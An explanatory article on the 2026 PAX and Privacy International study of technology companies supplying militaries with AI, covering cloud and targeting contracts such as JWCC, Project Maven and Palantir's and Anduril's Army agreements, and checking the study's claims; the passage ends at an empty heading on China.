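# "When Algorithms Go to War": the PAX and Privacy International report on the militarisation of AI

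## The report, its terms and how it was made

PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) studies the companies that supply armed forces with artificial intelligence and the computing power behind it. PAX is a Dutch peace organisation; Privacy International is a London charity that works against surveillance by states and companies. The study profiles seventeen companies, all but one of them American. It describes how firms that grew rich on search engines, online shopping and office software have become military suppliers, and how long-established arms makers are building AI and autonomy into their weapons. The two organisations see these changes as one development. The study ends with demands to states, companies and investors, first among them binding international rules.

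Frank Slijper, who researches the arms trade at PAX, wrote the report with Ilia Siatitsa and Ioannis Kouvakas, lawyers at Privacy International. The cover is dated June 2026, and Privacy International put the text online on 29 June, though some listings give November. The three writers ended their research in early May, so the report includes nothing later.

### Two campaigning organisations

PAX grew out of two Christian peace movements in the Netherlands. One of them, the Interchurch Peace Council, helped organise the mass protests against American cruise missiles in the early 1980s. PAX has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, when it helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2019 it published *Don't be evil?*, which ranked fifty technology companies by the risk that their work would contribute to such weapons and put 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, in the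 category of highest concern. Slijper co-wrote that study too.

Privacy International dates from 1990 and works largely through investigations and lawsuits. In a case it had brought against the British government, the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that states may not make telecoms companies hand over everyone's communications data to the security services. Privacy International's work on data led it to weapons. In its podcast episode *Militarisation of Tech*, its executive director, Gus Hosein, sums up the subject as "when tech goes to war" but then calls it "both richer and darker than that".

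Both organisations write to persuade, and their language reflects it. PAX's *When algorithms go to war*, a web article with the same title as the study, gives the reasons for writing it: the largest technology firms have embraced military work since Donald Trump's second term began, they have closer access to the presidency than before, and PAX considers that combination "toxic" wherever democracy and the rule of law are at risk. PAX also describes a genocide in Gaza, a term Israel's government rejects, and holds that Nvidia has direct links to arms companies that "enabled atrocities". The contract records behind the profiles are no less reliable for this, but readers need to distinguish them from PAX's judgements, which often appear in the same sentence.

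There is little record of how the study was received. PulseAugur, a site that gathers posts about AI, lists one post on the social network Mastodon, which repeats the publishers' own description almost word for word. This is far too little to judge how many people read the study or whether any government or company took notice. Privacy International treats the study as part of a longer campaign. It keeps web pages on companies in military technology, took recommendations to UN discussions in Geneva two weeks before the study came out, and has since published an essay on satellites with both civilian and military uses.

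### Six findings, and two strengths of wording

PAX and Privacy International put six key findings at the head of the study. In paraphrase:

1. The technology and arms sectors are merging into a new military-industrial complex. (The phrase is President Eisenhower's, from his farewell address of 1961, where he warned of the joint influence of the armed forces and their suppliers.)
2. Companies have given up their own ethical and legal red lines.
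3. Weapons with growing autonomy are spreading, and armies are trying them out in battle.
4. AI systems that advise on targets speed up the path to a strike so far that people can no longer exercise meaningful control.
5. The same technologies drive mass surveillance and wear away privacy, in war and in peacetime policing alike.
6. Civilian digital infrastructure has become both a weapon and a target.

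These claims need different kinds of evidence. A reader can test the third and the sixth by looking for examples, such as a weapon in use or a data centre under attack. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a thing happens, but more would be needed to show that it is spreading. The first claim is about a trend, so testing it requires a comparison with an earlier period. The fourth is about cause and effect inside a command post, which outsiders can rarely observe.

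The list is also stronger than the summary that the two organisations print a few lines below it. According to the list, human control has become impossible and companies have abandoned their red lines. In the summary, decision-support systems "weaken" human control and the companies' commitments suffer "erosion". It is fairer to hold the study to the milder wording. A single officer who properly examines a machine's suggestion and rejects it is enough to refute "impossible", but not "weaken". PAX also recounts in its own web article that the Pentagon dropped the AI company Anthropic after it insisted that the military not use its programs for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, which is an exception to the finding that companies have abandoned their red lines. Anthropic has no profile in the study, so the finding may still describe the companies that do, but it goes too far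 as a statement about companies in general.

### The vocabulary

The two organisations define the *militarisation of tech* as all the processes that blur the line between civilian, security and military uses of *data-intensive technologies*, a term that covers AI and the chips, data centres, cloud services and networks it runs on. This includes both a cloud account that holds an army's payroll and a program that proposes houses to bomb, and a profile that lists contracts by value may give more space to the payroll. The definition is broad because a military can move the same rented servers from one job to the other without telling anyone outside, but as a result a "military tie" in the study can be nearly anything from office software to a missile.

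An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a person, who then decides. In practice, the difference between them depends on what that person does. Someone with twenty seconds per suggestion and no access to the underlying data may add very little, so PAX and Privacy International are as concerned about advisory software as about weapons that fire on their own.

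The *kill chain* is the military's own name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The six steps in US doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software mostly speeds up the early steps, by sorting through drone footage, intercepted calls and satellite images faster than analysts can. Commanders value the speed because a mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes. Critics answer that the hours analysts once spent also gave people time to notice mistakes, such as a school identified as a target.

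*Meaningful human control* is a disputed standard for whether people still have enough say in a use of force. They must understand it, exercise judgement over it and be able to stop it. No treaty defines the term. The Pentagon avoids it, and its directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders free to decide how much is appropriate. The two sides often talk past each other because they use different standards. An American official can report full compliance with the directive while PAX maintains that control was absent, and both can have their facts right.

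Both standards rest on *international humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict. It obliges those who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from fighters and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. For companies, the study relies on a softer instrument, *human rights due diligence*, which is a firm's own process for finding, preventing and answering for harm linked to its products and customers.

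Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* starts from the premise that such weapons depend on large-scale collection and processing of personal data to identify, select and attack. This is true of systems that hunt particular people by their phones, faces or habits, but it fits other autonomous weapons poorly. Israel's Harpy, a 1980s design, is a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. It homes in on radar emissions and needs no personal data. The premise therefore applies to only some autonomous weapons, although they are the ones with which a mistake most directly kills a civilian.

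### Three layers

The study sorts the companies using a model from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that divides military AI into hardware, general software and application layers. Hardware includes processors, servers and network equipment. General software, such as a cloud platform, a database or a large language model, has many customers and many uses. The application layer consists of products built for a particular military task.

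A system that flags vehicles in drone video may use processors from Nvidia and network switches from Cisco. The video might be stored on a cloud service from Amazon or Microsoft, where a general image-recognition model analyses it first. The military software runs on top of these layers, recognises rocket launchers and sends their coordinates to an artillery unit. The supplier of each layer knows a different amount about how its product is used. The company that writes the military software knows its exact purpose, because the customer specified it. A cloud provider knows the customer but may know little about the workload. A chip maker often knows neither, since its product reaches the end user through a server manufacturer and a distributor.

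That difference matters to the argument about responsibility. Technology companies tend to stress how little they can see of the end use, and this defence sounds better the lower the company's layer. PAX and Privacy International reply that the top layer cannot work without the lower ones, and that ignorance of the end use is partly a choice, because a supplier can ask its customers, write limits into its terms and refuse some sales. Both points are sound, but how much a supplier could have found out differs from one deal to the next and cannot be judged from the model alone. Companies can also work in more than one layer. Microsoft, for example, rents out general cloud services and has also developed a very specific application, a combat headset for infantry.

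### From ARPANET to Ukraine

The study places its companies in a short history that complicates the first finding. American computing began largely as a military project. In the 1950s IBM built the machines for SAGE, the air-defence network that watched for Soviet bombers. In the early 1960s the Minuteman II missile and Apollo programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, at prices no private customer would have paid. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency financed ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which linked its first four sites in California and Utah in 1969. For some decades the state was the first customer for new computing technology, and the civilian market followed.

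The consumer boom of the 1990s reversed this. Home computers, the web and mobile phones created a market that no defence ministry could match, and chip makers began releasing new generations faster than the Pentagon could approve a purchase. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to buy to commercial standards wherever they could and to stop writing their own specifications for everything. Cold War budgets were shrinking at the same time, and arms makers merged into a handful of *primes*, the large established contractors that still dominate the trade. Amazon and Google grew up in these years and hardly needed the Pentagon.

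By the 2010s US officials saw that distance as a problem. In 2015 the defence secretary, Ash Carter, opened an office in Silicon Valley, later named the Defense Innovation Unit, to draw start-ups and commercial technology firms into military work with faster, simpler contracts. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply AI to drone footage. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainian units connected, Microsoft and Amazon helped move government data out of reach of Russian missiles, and both armies attached explosives to consumer drones. This was a matter of survival for Ukraine's government, but PAX sees the war as a testing ground from which these methods spread to wars with weaker justification.

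SIPRI estimates that worldwide military spending rose from USD 2,718 billion in 2024 to USD 2,887 billion in 2025. The total doesn't show how much governments spend on AI, because it also includes salaries, pensions, fuel and ammunition, but it does explain why companies that once avoided military work are now interested in it.

The phrase "two once-distinct sectors" is accurate only for the period from roughly the late 1980s to the mid-2010s. Over the longer run, the sectors are rejoining. What has changed is who owns the infrastructure. The Pentagon owned ARPANET, but SpaceX owns Starlink, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle own the data centres on which ministries now run their software. Armies that once commissioned and kept their infrastructure now rent much of it from firms that have other customers and their own plans. The dangerous concentration of power that PAX and Privacy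 International see in a few such firms stems more from this change of ownership than from how long the two sectors have been linked.

### How seventeen companies got in

PAX and Privacy International started with the fourteen US technology companies that had a market value above USD 250 billion. They dropped Apple, Broadcom, Micron and Netflix because they found no relevant military contracts for them. They moved Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and businesses, into a separate category, the *neo-primes*: newer contractors that are financed by venture capital and compete with the primes for weapons and software programmes. They added SpaceX to the remaining nine, although the company was still unlisted and had no stock-market value to measure. They also included a second neo-prime, Anduril, which makes drones and military software, and the world's five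 largest arms producers.

| Group | Companies | How they came in |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | AMD, Cisco, IBM, Nvidia | Market value above USD 250 billion, with military contracts |
| Cloud, software and generative AI | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | The same, except SpaceX, which the writers added while it was unlisted |
| Neo-primes | Anduril, Palantir | Palantir passed the threshold and changed group; Anduril was an addition |
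| Arms producers | BAE Systems, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX | The five largest in the world |

The report also briefly covers China, which the two organisations consider the only other state with comparable capacity. They say they deliberately weighted their selection of companies towards the biggest players, and describe it as "by design, not exhaustive".

The choice makes sense for a campaign, because anyone who wants rules for military AI needs to know which firms the rules would have to cover, and the biggest suppliers are the obvious place to start. The selection is a little uneven, though. If an unlisted company can be included because of its importance, OpenAI and Anthropic qualified as much as SpaceX by early 2026: investors valued each of them above the same USD 250 billion, and both had done business with the Pentagon. The study mentions them in connection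 with other companies but does not profile them. It stops at the fifth-largest arms producer, which excludes Boeing, sixth in SIPRI's ranking for 2024 and not far behind. It also leaves out smaller specialists altogether, including Germany's Helsing and Israel's Elbit, which work entirely or mostly in military technology.

A search for contracts is also a poor way to screen chip makers. A company such as Micron, which makes memory, sells mainly to firms that build its chips into other products, so a missile can contain Micron memory even if Micron has no agreement with a defence ministry. We can infer from the absence of a contract that a company is not a direct supplier, but we learn much less about where its chips end up.

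### What contracts can and cannot establish

The profiles are desk research, based on public material such as contract announcements, company statements and press investigations. The writers did not observe any of these systems in use. Their sources are enough to establish, with little doubt, that the companies have ties to the armed forces and to each other, and what kind of ties these are. A US government contract notice is good evidence of what a company agreed to supply and to which part of the armed forces, and usually also of when and at what maximum price. With enough notices, one can distinguish companies that rent out general cloud storage from those that build targeting software, and see which firms repeatedly work as partners.

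The report cannot show how common military business is among technology companies, because the writers chose the seventeen companies it profiles for having such business. In the first screening, before the writers sorted companies by contracts, ten of the fourteen largest US technology companies had relevant military contracts. This is the only figure in the study that resembles a frequency. The share is high, but it covers only a few very large companies in one country, and the writers judged which contracts were "relevant", so it does not describe the technology industry as a whole. To estimate how common such contracts are across the industry, a researcher would have to draw a sample of companies first and look for contracts afterwards.

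The available evidence also depends on how much each government publishes. The Pentagon announces every contract of USD 7.5 million or more on the day of the award, unless secrecy prevents it. China has no comparable practice, and many European ministries release less than the Pentagon. The study's tilt towards the United States therefore reflects both American dominance and American openness, and public records alone cannot show how much each contributes. Classified work is missing from the public record in every country, so the documented ties are a minimum.

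Nvidia's published sales figures by country don't show what share of its revenue is ultimately military. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) summarises the company's annual accounts, which divide sales by where the direct customer has its headquarters: USD 149.6 billion for the United States and USD 19.7 billion for China with Hong Kong. An American server manufacturer that buys processors and sells the finished machines to an air force is counted like any other American customer. The military share matters for the remedy that PAX and Privacy International have in mind, because a company that earns two per cent of its income from armies can give up that business if its staff, customers or shareholders press hard enough, whereas Lockheed Martin depends too heavily on military sales to do so.

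Effects are even harder to establish. Before a contract can lead to a civilian's death, the company has to deliver the product, the army has to put it into service, an officer has to use it in planning a particular attack, and its output has to change what the officer would otherwise have done. Contract records cover the first step and sometimes the second. Establishing the later steps requires witnesses, internal documents or access to the units concerned, and the last also requires a comparison with decisions that people made without the software. Supporters of military AI who promise that better analysis will spare civilians are also predicting an effect, and a list of purchases supports their prediction no better than it supports the fear that PAX expresses.

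### Some facts checked

A study made of hundreds of small facts will have errors, and a few spot checks help show what kind. Most of the errors below are loose wording or minor mistakes of detail, but one misdates a large contract by more than two years.

The label "venture-backed" for the neo-primes suits Anduril. For Palantir, it describes the company's early funding. Palantir has been publicly traded since 2020 and was included in the selection because of its stock-market value.

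Contract values need more care because governments often announce a *ceiling*, the most that may be spent under a contract, which can be far above what they commit or ever pay. PAX is inconsistent about identifying ceilings, even within one paragraph of its web article. It describes an intelligence agency's contract with Amazon as "worth up to" USD 10 billion, but a Pentagon cloud contract with four companies as a "USD 9 billion" one, though that figure was also a ceiling.

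The study's clearest error is dating Microsoft's USD 22 billion contract for army headsets to 2018. The headset, a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens goggles, projects maps, night vision and aiming marks into a soldier's field of view. The Army bought it in two stages. Auganix's *US Army awards Microsoft $22 billion IVAS contract* dates the first contract, for prototypes, to November 2018, and Mackie (2021), in *Microsoft HoloLens at Center of $22 Billion U.S. Army Contract*, cites an estimate of USD 480 million for it. The second contract, for production, was some 45 times as large and came in March 2021. Gill (2021), in *Army awards Microsoft contract worth up to $21.9B for IVAS*, reported the Army's announcement on the 31st of that month. The study evidently pairs the date of the first contract with the value of the second.

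The price was also a maximum. According to Breaking Defense (2021), the agreement ran for five years with an option on five more, and the maximum of USD 21.88 billion came from a Microsoft email; neither the company nor the Army had included it in their public announcements. There was no minimum figure, and Congress, which doubted the goggles, had just cut the programme's 2021 funding by USD 230 million. Breaking Defense and Gill both kept the words "up to" in their headlines, but O'Brien (2021), in *Microsoft wins $22 billion deal making headsets for U.S. Army*, opened his Associated Press report by saying that Microsoft had won a contract of nearly USD 22 billion, and the number has circulated without that qualification ever since. Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft in 2025.

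The wrong year distorts the chronology. In 2018 Google gave way to staff protests and decided not to renew its work on Project Maven. Dating Microsoft's USD 22 billion contract to the same year suggests that Microsoft took on a huge military project just as Google drew back. In 2018 Microsoft had only a prototype order, which its own employees protested against a few months later.

The other error is the study's statement that Nvidia "bought" Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained AI models (and is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI). Groq announced a non-exclusive licence for its technology, under which its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to Nvidia, while Groq would continue as an independent company with a new chief executive. Nvidia also called the deal a non-exclusive licensing agreement in its results,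 and The Energy Mag found the deal, dated December 2025, described the same way in the annual report.

The study is therefore legally wrong to call the deal a purchase, but the error is smaller in substance. Groq's founder and its president joined Nvidia, which also gained the right to use Groq's technology and by August 2026 had a chip called the Groq 3 LPX in full production. CNBC reported a price of about USD 20 billion at the time, more than most outright takeovers cost. But Groq kept its cloud service and can license the same designs to others, including arms makers, without Nvidia's permission. A purchase would have removed that option and given Nvidia Groq's customers as well, which matters in a study of how few companies control the hardware behind military AI.

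## Government contracts with technology companies

The largest contracts that PAX and Privacy International list for the big technology companies, apart from the Army's headsets, are for cloud computing. The agency rents servers, storage and software and pays for what it uses. For secret material, the companies run separate data centres that meet the government's security rules. The contract notices rarely show what the agency will run on the rented machines.

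### The cloud contracts

The CIA moved first, hiring Amazon alone in 2013 for about USD 600 million over ten years. In November 2020 it replaced that arrangement with the Commercial Cloud Enterprise, under which Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders from the whole US intelligence community for up to fifteen years. The CIA has never published a value for the newer contract, but its 2019 planning documents estimated demand at tens of billions of dollars.

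In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft as the sole supplier for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to USD 10 billion. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's dislike of its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the choice. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, when hardly any work had been done, and replaced it in December 2022 with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for each order under JWCC until June 2028, with a combined limit of USD 9 billion. The services range from ordinary office computing to top-secret storage and portable servers that troops can take into the field.

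The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has its own contract with Amazon, code-named "Wild and Stormy" and worth up to USD 10 billion. The agency first chose Amazon in 2021. Microsoft protested, the government's auditors found fault with the way the NSA had compared the bids, and the agency repeated the evaluation and picked Amazon again in April 2022. It wanted to move intelligence data from its own servers to commercial ones. Of the big cloud contracts, this one has the clearest link to the finding about mass surveillance, because storing and searching intercepted communications is the customer's main business. (Amazon and Google also supply Israel's government, under a contract called Project Nimbus.)

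### Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril

The newer contractors sell more specific products. In the summer of 2025 the US Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir. According to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026), the agreement could be worth up to USD 10 billion over a decade and is meant to consolidate data and software across the Army. It combined 75 existing contracts: 15 between the Army and Palantir, and 60 through which other companies supplied Palantir's software to the Army. Part of the USD 10 billion therefore replaces existing spending. The Army also said that it was not obliged to buy that much and expected volume discounts.

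SpaceX's military business runs under the name Starshield, a government version of the Starlink satellite network. Press reports in early 2024 revealed its largest known contract, a secret USD 1.8 billion deal signed in 2021 with the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates America's spy satellites, for a network of hundreds of spy satellites. In a smaller, public deal in September 2023, the Space Force bought a year of Starshield communications for at most USD 70 million. It did so through a programme in which many approved suppliers share a spending ceiling, which it raised in 2024 from USD 900 million to USD 13 billion. SpaceX has won most of the programme's orders.

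Anduril's early military sales were mainly for defence against drones. Special Operations Command gave it a ten-year contract worth up to USD 968 million in January 2022, and the Marine Corps gave it one worth up to USD 642 million in March 2025. In March 2026 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Anduril, modelled on Palantir's and worth up to USD 20 billion over ten years. The agreement combines more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements for the company's hardware and software.

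| Year | Customer and contract | Supplier | Most that the customer may spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIA, Commercial Cloud Enterprise | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | No published figure |
| 2021 | National Reconnaissance Office, spy satellites | SpaceX | USD 1.8 billion, from press reports |
| 2022 | NSA, "Wild and Stormy" | Amazon | USD 10 billion |
| 2022 | Pentagon, JWCC | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | USD 9 billion, shared |
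| 2024 | Pentagon, Maven Smart System | Palantir | USD 1.275 billion since May 2025 |
| 2025 | Army, enterprise agreement | Palantir | USD 10 billion over ten years |
| 2026 | Army, enterprise agreement | Anduril | USD 20 billion over ten years |

The amounts in the last column cannot be meaningfully added together, because some cover one company and others cover several, the periods differ, and the two Army agreements absorb older contracts.

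### Project Maven

Maven is much smaller than the cloud contracts, but it is the best-documented case of commercial AI entering the kill chain. It began because American drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some footage went unseen. The fullest public account of what followed is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper illustrates the shortage of analysts with a commercial example from Maxar, a satellite company, whose technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

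The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software examine video footage before human analysts did. The project used ordinary computer vision. People drew boxes around objects in thousands of video frames and labelled them. A model trained on these examples then marked vehicles, buildings and people in new footage for an analyst to check. The first version was meant to recognise 38 kinds of object. By the end of 2017, American forces were using it in the campaign against Islamic State.

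Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor, for about USD 9 million. It supplied machine-learning software and help in using it. Most of its staff learned of the work from the press in March 2018. Management said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. They argued that better image analysis would help the military choose whom to strike, however the contract described the work. On 1 June 2018 Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It has since rewritten those principles.

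Leaving the programme cost Google little directly, since USD 9 million was less than a hundredth of one per cent of its 2017 revenue. However, internal emails show that managers had hoped the work would eventually bring in as much as USD 250 million a year. The protest did little to slow the Pentagon. CSIS reports that Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the programme's main industrial partner ever since. Google's refusal might have achieved more if the other suppliers had refused too, which is why PAX and Privacy International put binding rules ahead of voluntary restraint.

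#### What the Maven Smart System does

Under Palantir, the drone-video project grew into something its critics had feared in 2018. "Maven" is now the name of a whole programme, including the image-recognition models. Officers see the models' output and act on it through a platform called the Maven Smart System, which shows a digital map with data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the platform in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. The number has grown since.

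In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike goes roughly as follows. A model finds a possible target in live video and marks it with a yellow box. The user selects the target, and the program lists nearby aircraft or other weapons, with each one's distance, fuel and the time it would need. An algorithm can also rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen, and watches the result through the same sensors. All six steps of the kill chain run through one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had previously taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

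Much of the time the software saves is therefore time spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Giving them more time to think could improve their judgement, but if commanders use the time to strike more targets, each target may get no more thought than before. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it supports this by describing the interface and does not measure errors.

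The evidence for speed is better, though still imprecise. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also reports that American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in 2026, which it calls ten times what was possible before. Volume alone cannot justify that comparison, because on one day in March 2003 the coalition flew about 1,700 sorties over Iraq and fired some 500 cruise missiles, using target lists that large staffs had prepared over months. The gain is more plausible if it measures targets per analyst, or targets that forces find and strike during the fighting.

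In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Palantir told its critics that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The demonstrations support this claim about the formal decision, since a person gives the order, but by then the software has found the object, labelled it and proposed a way to destroy it. CSIS's account has limits because it draws partly on Palantir documents that outsiders cannot read, and because one of its two writers, Gregory Allen, used to work on AI strategy at the Pentagon.

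#### From USD 480 million to USD 1.275 billion

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year agreement for the Maven Smart System worth up to USD 480 million. That September Palantir announced an extension to all the armed services. Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* notes that the Army had signed a separate USD 99.8 million contract for this extension. In May 2025 the Pentagon added USD 795 million to the original agreement and left its end date, May 2029, unchanged. The often-quoted total of nearly USD 1.3 billion excludes the Army contract. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reports that defence officials expected a surge in demand from the forces, but that questions remained about what the Pentagon planned to do with the system.

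The number of users is less certain. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Congress in 2024 that there were "tens of thousands", and press reports put the number at more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 for 2026 by starting from that number and applying Palantir's statement that use doubles every six months. Nobody has published a count, and having an account on the system does not show whether someone plans strikes or looks up fuel stocks.

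NATO bought a version of Palantir's map in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, its military headquarters in Belgium. The alliance said the purchase, which took six months, was one of the fastest in its history, but it did not publish the price. The purchase lets officers from many countries use the same map, including some whose governments have called for tighter rules on autonomous weapons than the United States accepts.

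In a memo of 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a *programme of record*, with its own place in the budget. The larger Maven programme, which moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023, already had that status. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg's reason, "stable funding and resourcing", and reports that every regional command was already using the platform. The memo gave the Pentagon's digital and AI office thirty days to take over supervision. For a supplier, the new status means that the military plans to pay for the product year after year and would have to make a deliberate decision to cancel it.

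For 2027 the Pentagon has requested USD 2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related program for managing battles. It wants both for a larger project to link every sensor to every weapon across the services and with allies. Congress's auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding that project and did not track progress towards concrete goals. The military must also replace Maven's language model after its dispute with Anthropic. Maven's position still looks secure, because the one-year request for the two programs is almost twice the ceiling of Palantir's five-year contract.

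### How a ceiling turns into money

Most of these agreements are *indefinite-delivery* contracts. The government first fixes the terms and a ceiling, then decides later how much to buy. Each purchase is a separately priced order. The agency commits money from its budget when it places the order and pays as the supplier delivers. The Pentagon committed no money when it signed the four JWCC contracts.

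Maven's records show how much the amounts can differ between stages of a contract. HigherGov, a commercial database of US contract records, lists a 166 per cent increase in the ceiling in May 2025, from USD 480 million to USD 1.275 billion. Spread evenly over five years, the new ceiling would be USD 255 million a year. Inside Defense called the increase "spending" in its headline, although the Pentagon had only gained permission to order more. According to another HigherGov record, Army Sustainment Command, which manages the Army's supplies, ordered a year of the Smart System in January 2026 for at most USD 3.2 million, of which about USD 2.1 million was still backlog. It would take nearly 400 such orders to reach USD 1.275 billion, and this one does not count towards that sum because the Army placed it under a different parent contract.

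A contract's ceiling can also understate a supplier's business. The Pentagon raised Maven's ceiling after one year and bought the same product through other contracts. The best measure would be the total value of orders under all the supplier's contracts, though compiling it takes much more work than quoting an announcement.

### Who depends on whom

On PAX and Privacy International's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together take in about USD 1,327 billion a year. If the Pentagon spent the entire USD 9 billion of JWCC in a single year, it would account for:

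9 ÷ 1,327 = 0.0068, or about 0.7 per cent of their revenue.

Spread evenly over its five and a half years, the contract would be worth about USD 1.6 billion a year, or 0.12 per cent of the four companies' combined annual sales. They take in USD 9 billion every two and a half days. The share has shrunk since PAX and Privacy International collected their figures, because Amazon's and Alphabet's sales grew by some USD 130 billion between 2024 and 2025.

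Comparing military contracts with total revenue makes the companies look less dependent on military work, since the total includes Amazon's shop and Google's advertising. Amazon's cloud division alone had sales of about USD 129 billion in 2025. If Amazon won a quarter of JWCC, the division would earn about USD 400 million a year from it, or 0.3 per cent of its sales. The NSA's contract and secret work would raise that share, but it would still be far below that of BAE Systems, which earns about 95 per cent of its revenue from military customers.

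Palantir is closer to the arms makers in its dependence on government contracts. A little over half of its 2025 revenue of USD 4.5 billion came from governments, including civilian agencies. If the Army spent the full value of its agreement with Palantir in equal yearly amounts, the company would receive USD 1 billion a year, more than a fifth of its 2025 revenue. Anduril sells almost entirely to governments. Palantir would lose much of its business if it left military work, whereas Amazon would lose a negligible share of its revenue.

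The armed forces depend on a small number of technology companies. Few companies can run top-secret data centres, and moving years of files and software from one cloud to another is slow and costly. In January 2026 the government placed an order with Palantir without competition, under a clause that applies when it believes only one company can supply what it needs. The government then has little say over price, and a supplier that withdrew could disrupt operations in a way Google could not in 2018. This dependence supports PAX and Privacy International's concern about a concentration of power.

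Technology companies depend on the government for more than revenue. It decides on mergers, export licences and tariffs, all of which matter far more to Amazon or Nvidia than any cloud order. It can also punish suppliers. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges other Pentagon contractors to remove Anthropic's models from their military work. A technology giant can easily afford to lose a military contract, but the consequences of losing the government's goodwill are much harder to predict.

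### Borders and immigration

Privacy International's *What is Militarisation of Tech?* describes defence-technology firms whose business is spreading from the battlefield to borders, policing and social programmes. US government contracts with Palantir and Anduril confirm this overlap. Palantir has supplied case-management software to the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, since 2014. In April 2025 it won a further USD 30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which helps ICE choose whom to deport and track who has left. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed a purchasing agreement with Palantir worth up to USD 1 billion. Anduril's surveillance towers, which use cameras, radar and AI to detect people crossing the desert, have stood on the Mexican border since 2018, and US border officials made them a programme of record in 2020. The military contracts did not always come first,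 however. Anduril worked for the border agency before it won its large military contracts, and later adapted its software for recognising people in the desert for use at military bases. Palantir worked for ICE for years before Maven.

### The same market in procurement data

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used Pentagon procurement data rather than a list of companies to track spending over time. It reports that contracts with companies specialising in AI have grown "exponentially" since Maven began in 2017, especially since 2020, and that the Pentagon increasingly directs its AI investments to a handful of firms. The first finding, that two sectors are merging, requires a comparison with an earlier period. The Brennan Center's analysis provides that comparison and supports the direction of the finding.

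Palantir and Anduril lead the growth in the procurement figures, and their shares of defence revenue have risen faster than those of most comparable contractors. Unlike the search, shopping and software giants that have also moved into military work, both sought government contracts from the start and did not make their fortunes from consumers. They are still small for the defence industry, where a new company can double its share several times before it threatens a prime contractor. Palantir's sales to the whole US government in 2025 came to about USD 1.9 billion, compared with more than USD 70 billion in total sales for Lockheed Martin and a Pentagon budget of USD 1 trillion for 2026.

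The Brennan Center is not neutral either, since it argues for stricter oversight. But it points out that buying a system does not prove that it works, which is easy to miss in a list of purchases. Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made errors, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming. The institute says the Pentagon has meanwhile cut back the offices that test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. It also doubts whether the Pentagon always has enough access to suppliers' proprietary systems to check how they perform.

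### China's purchases

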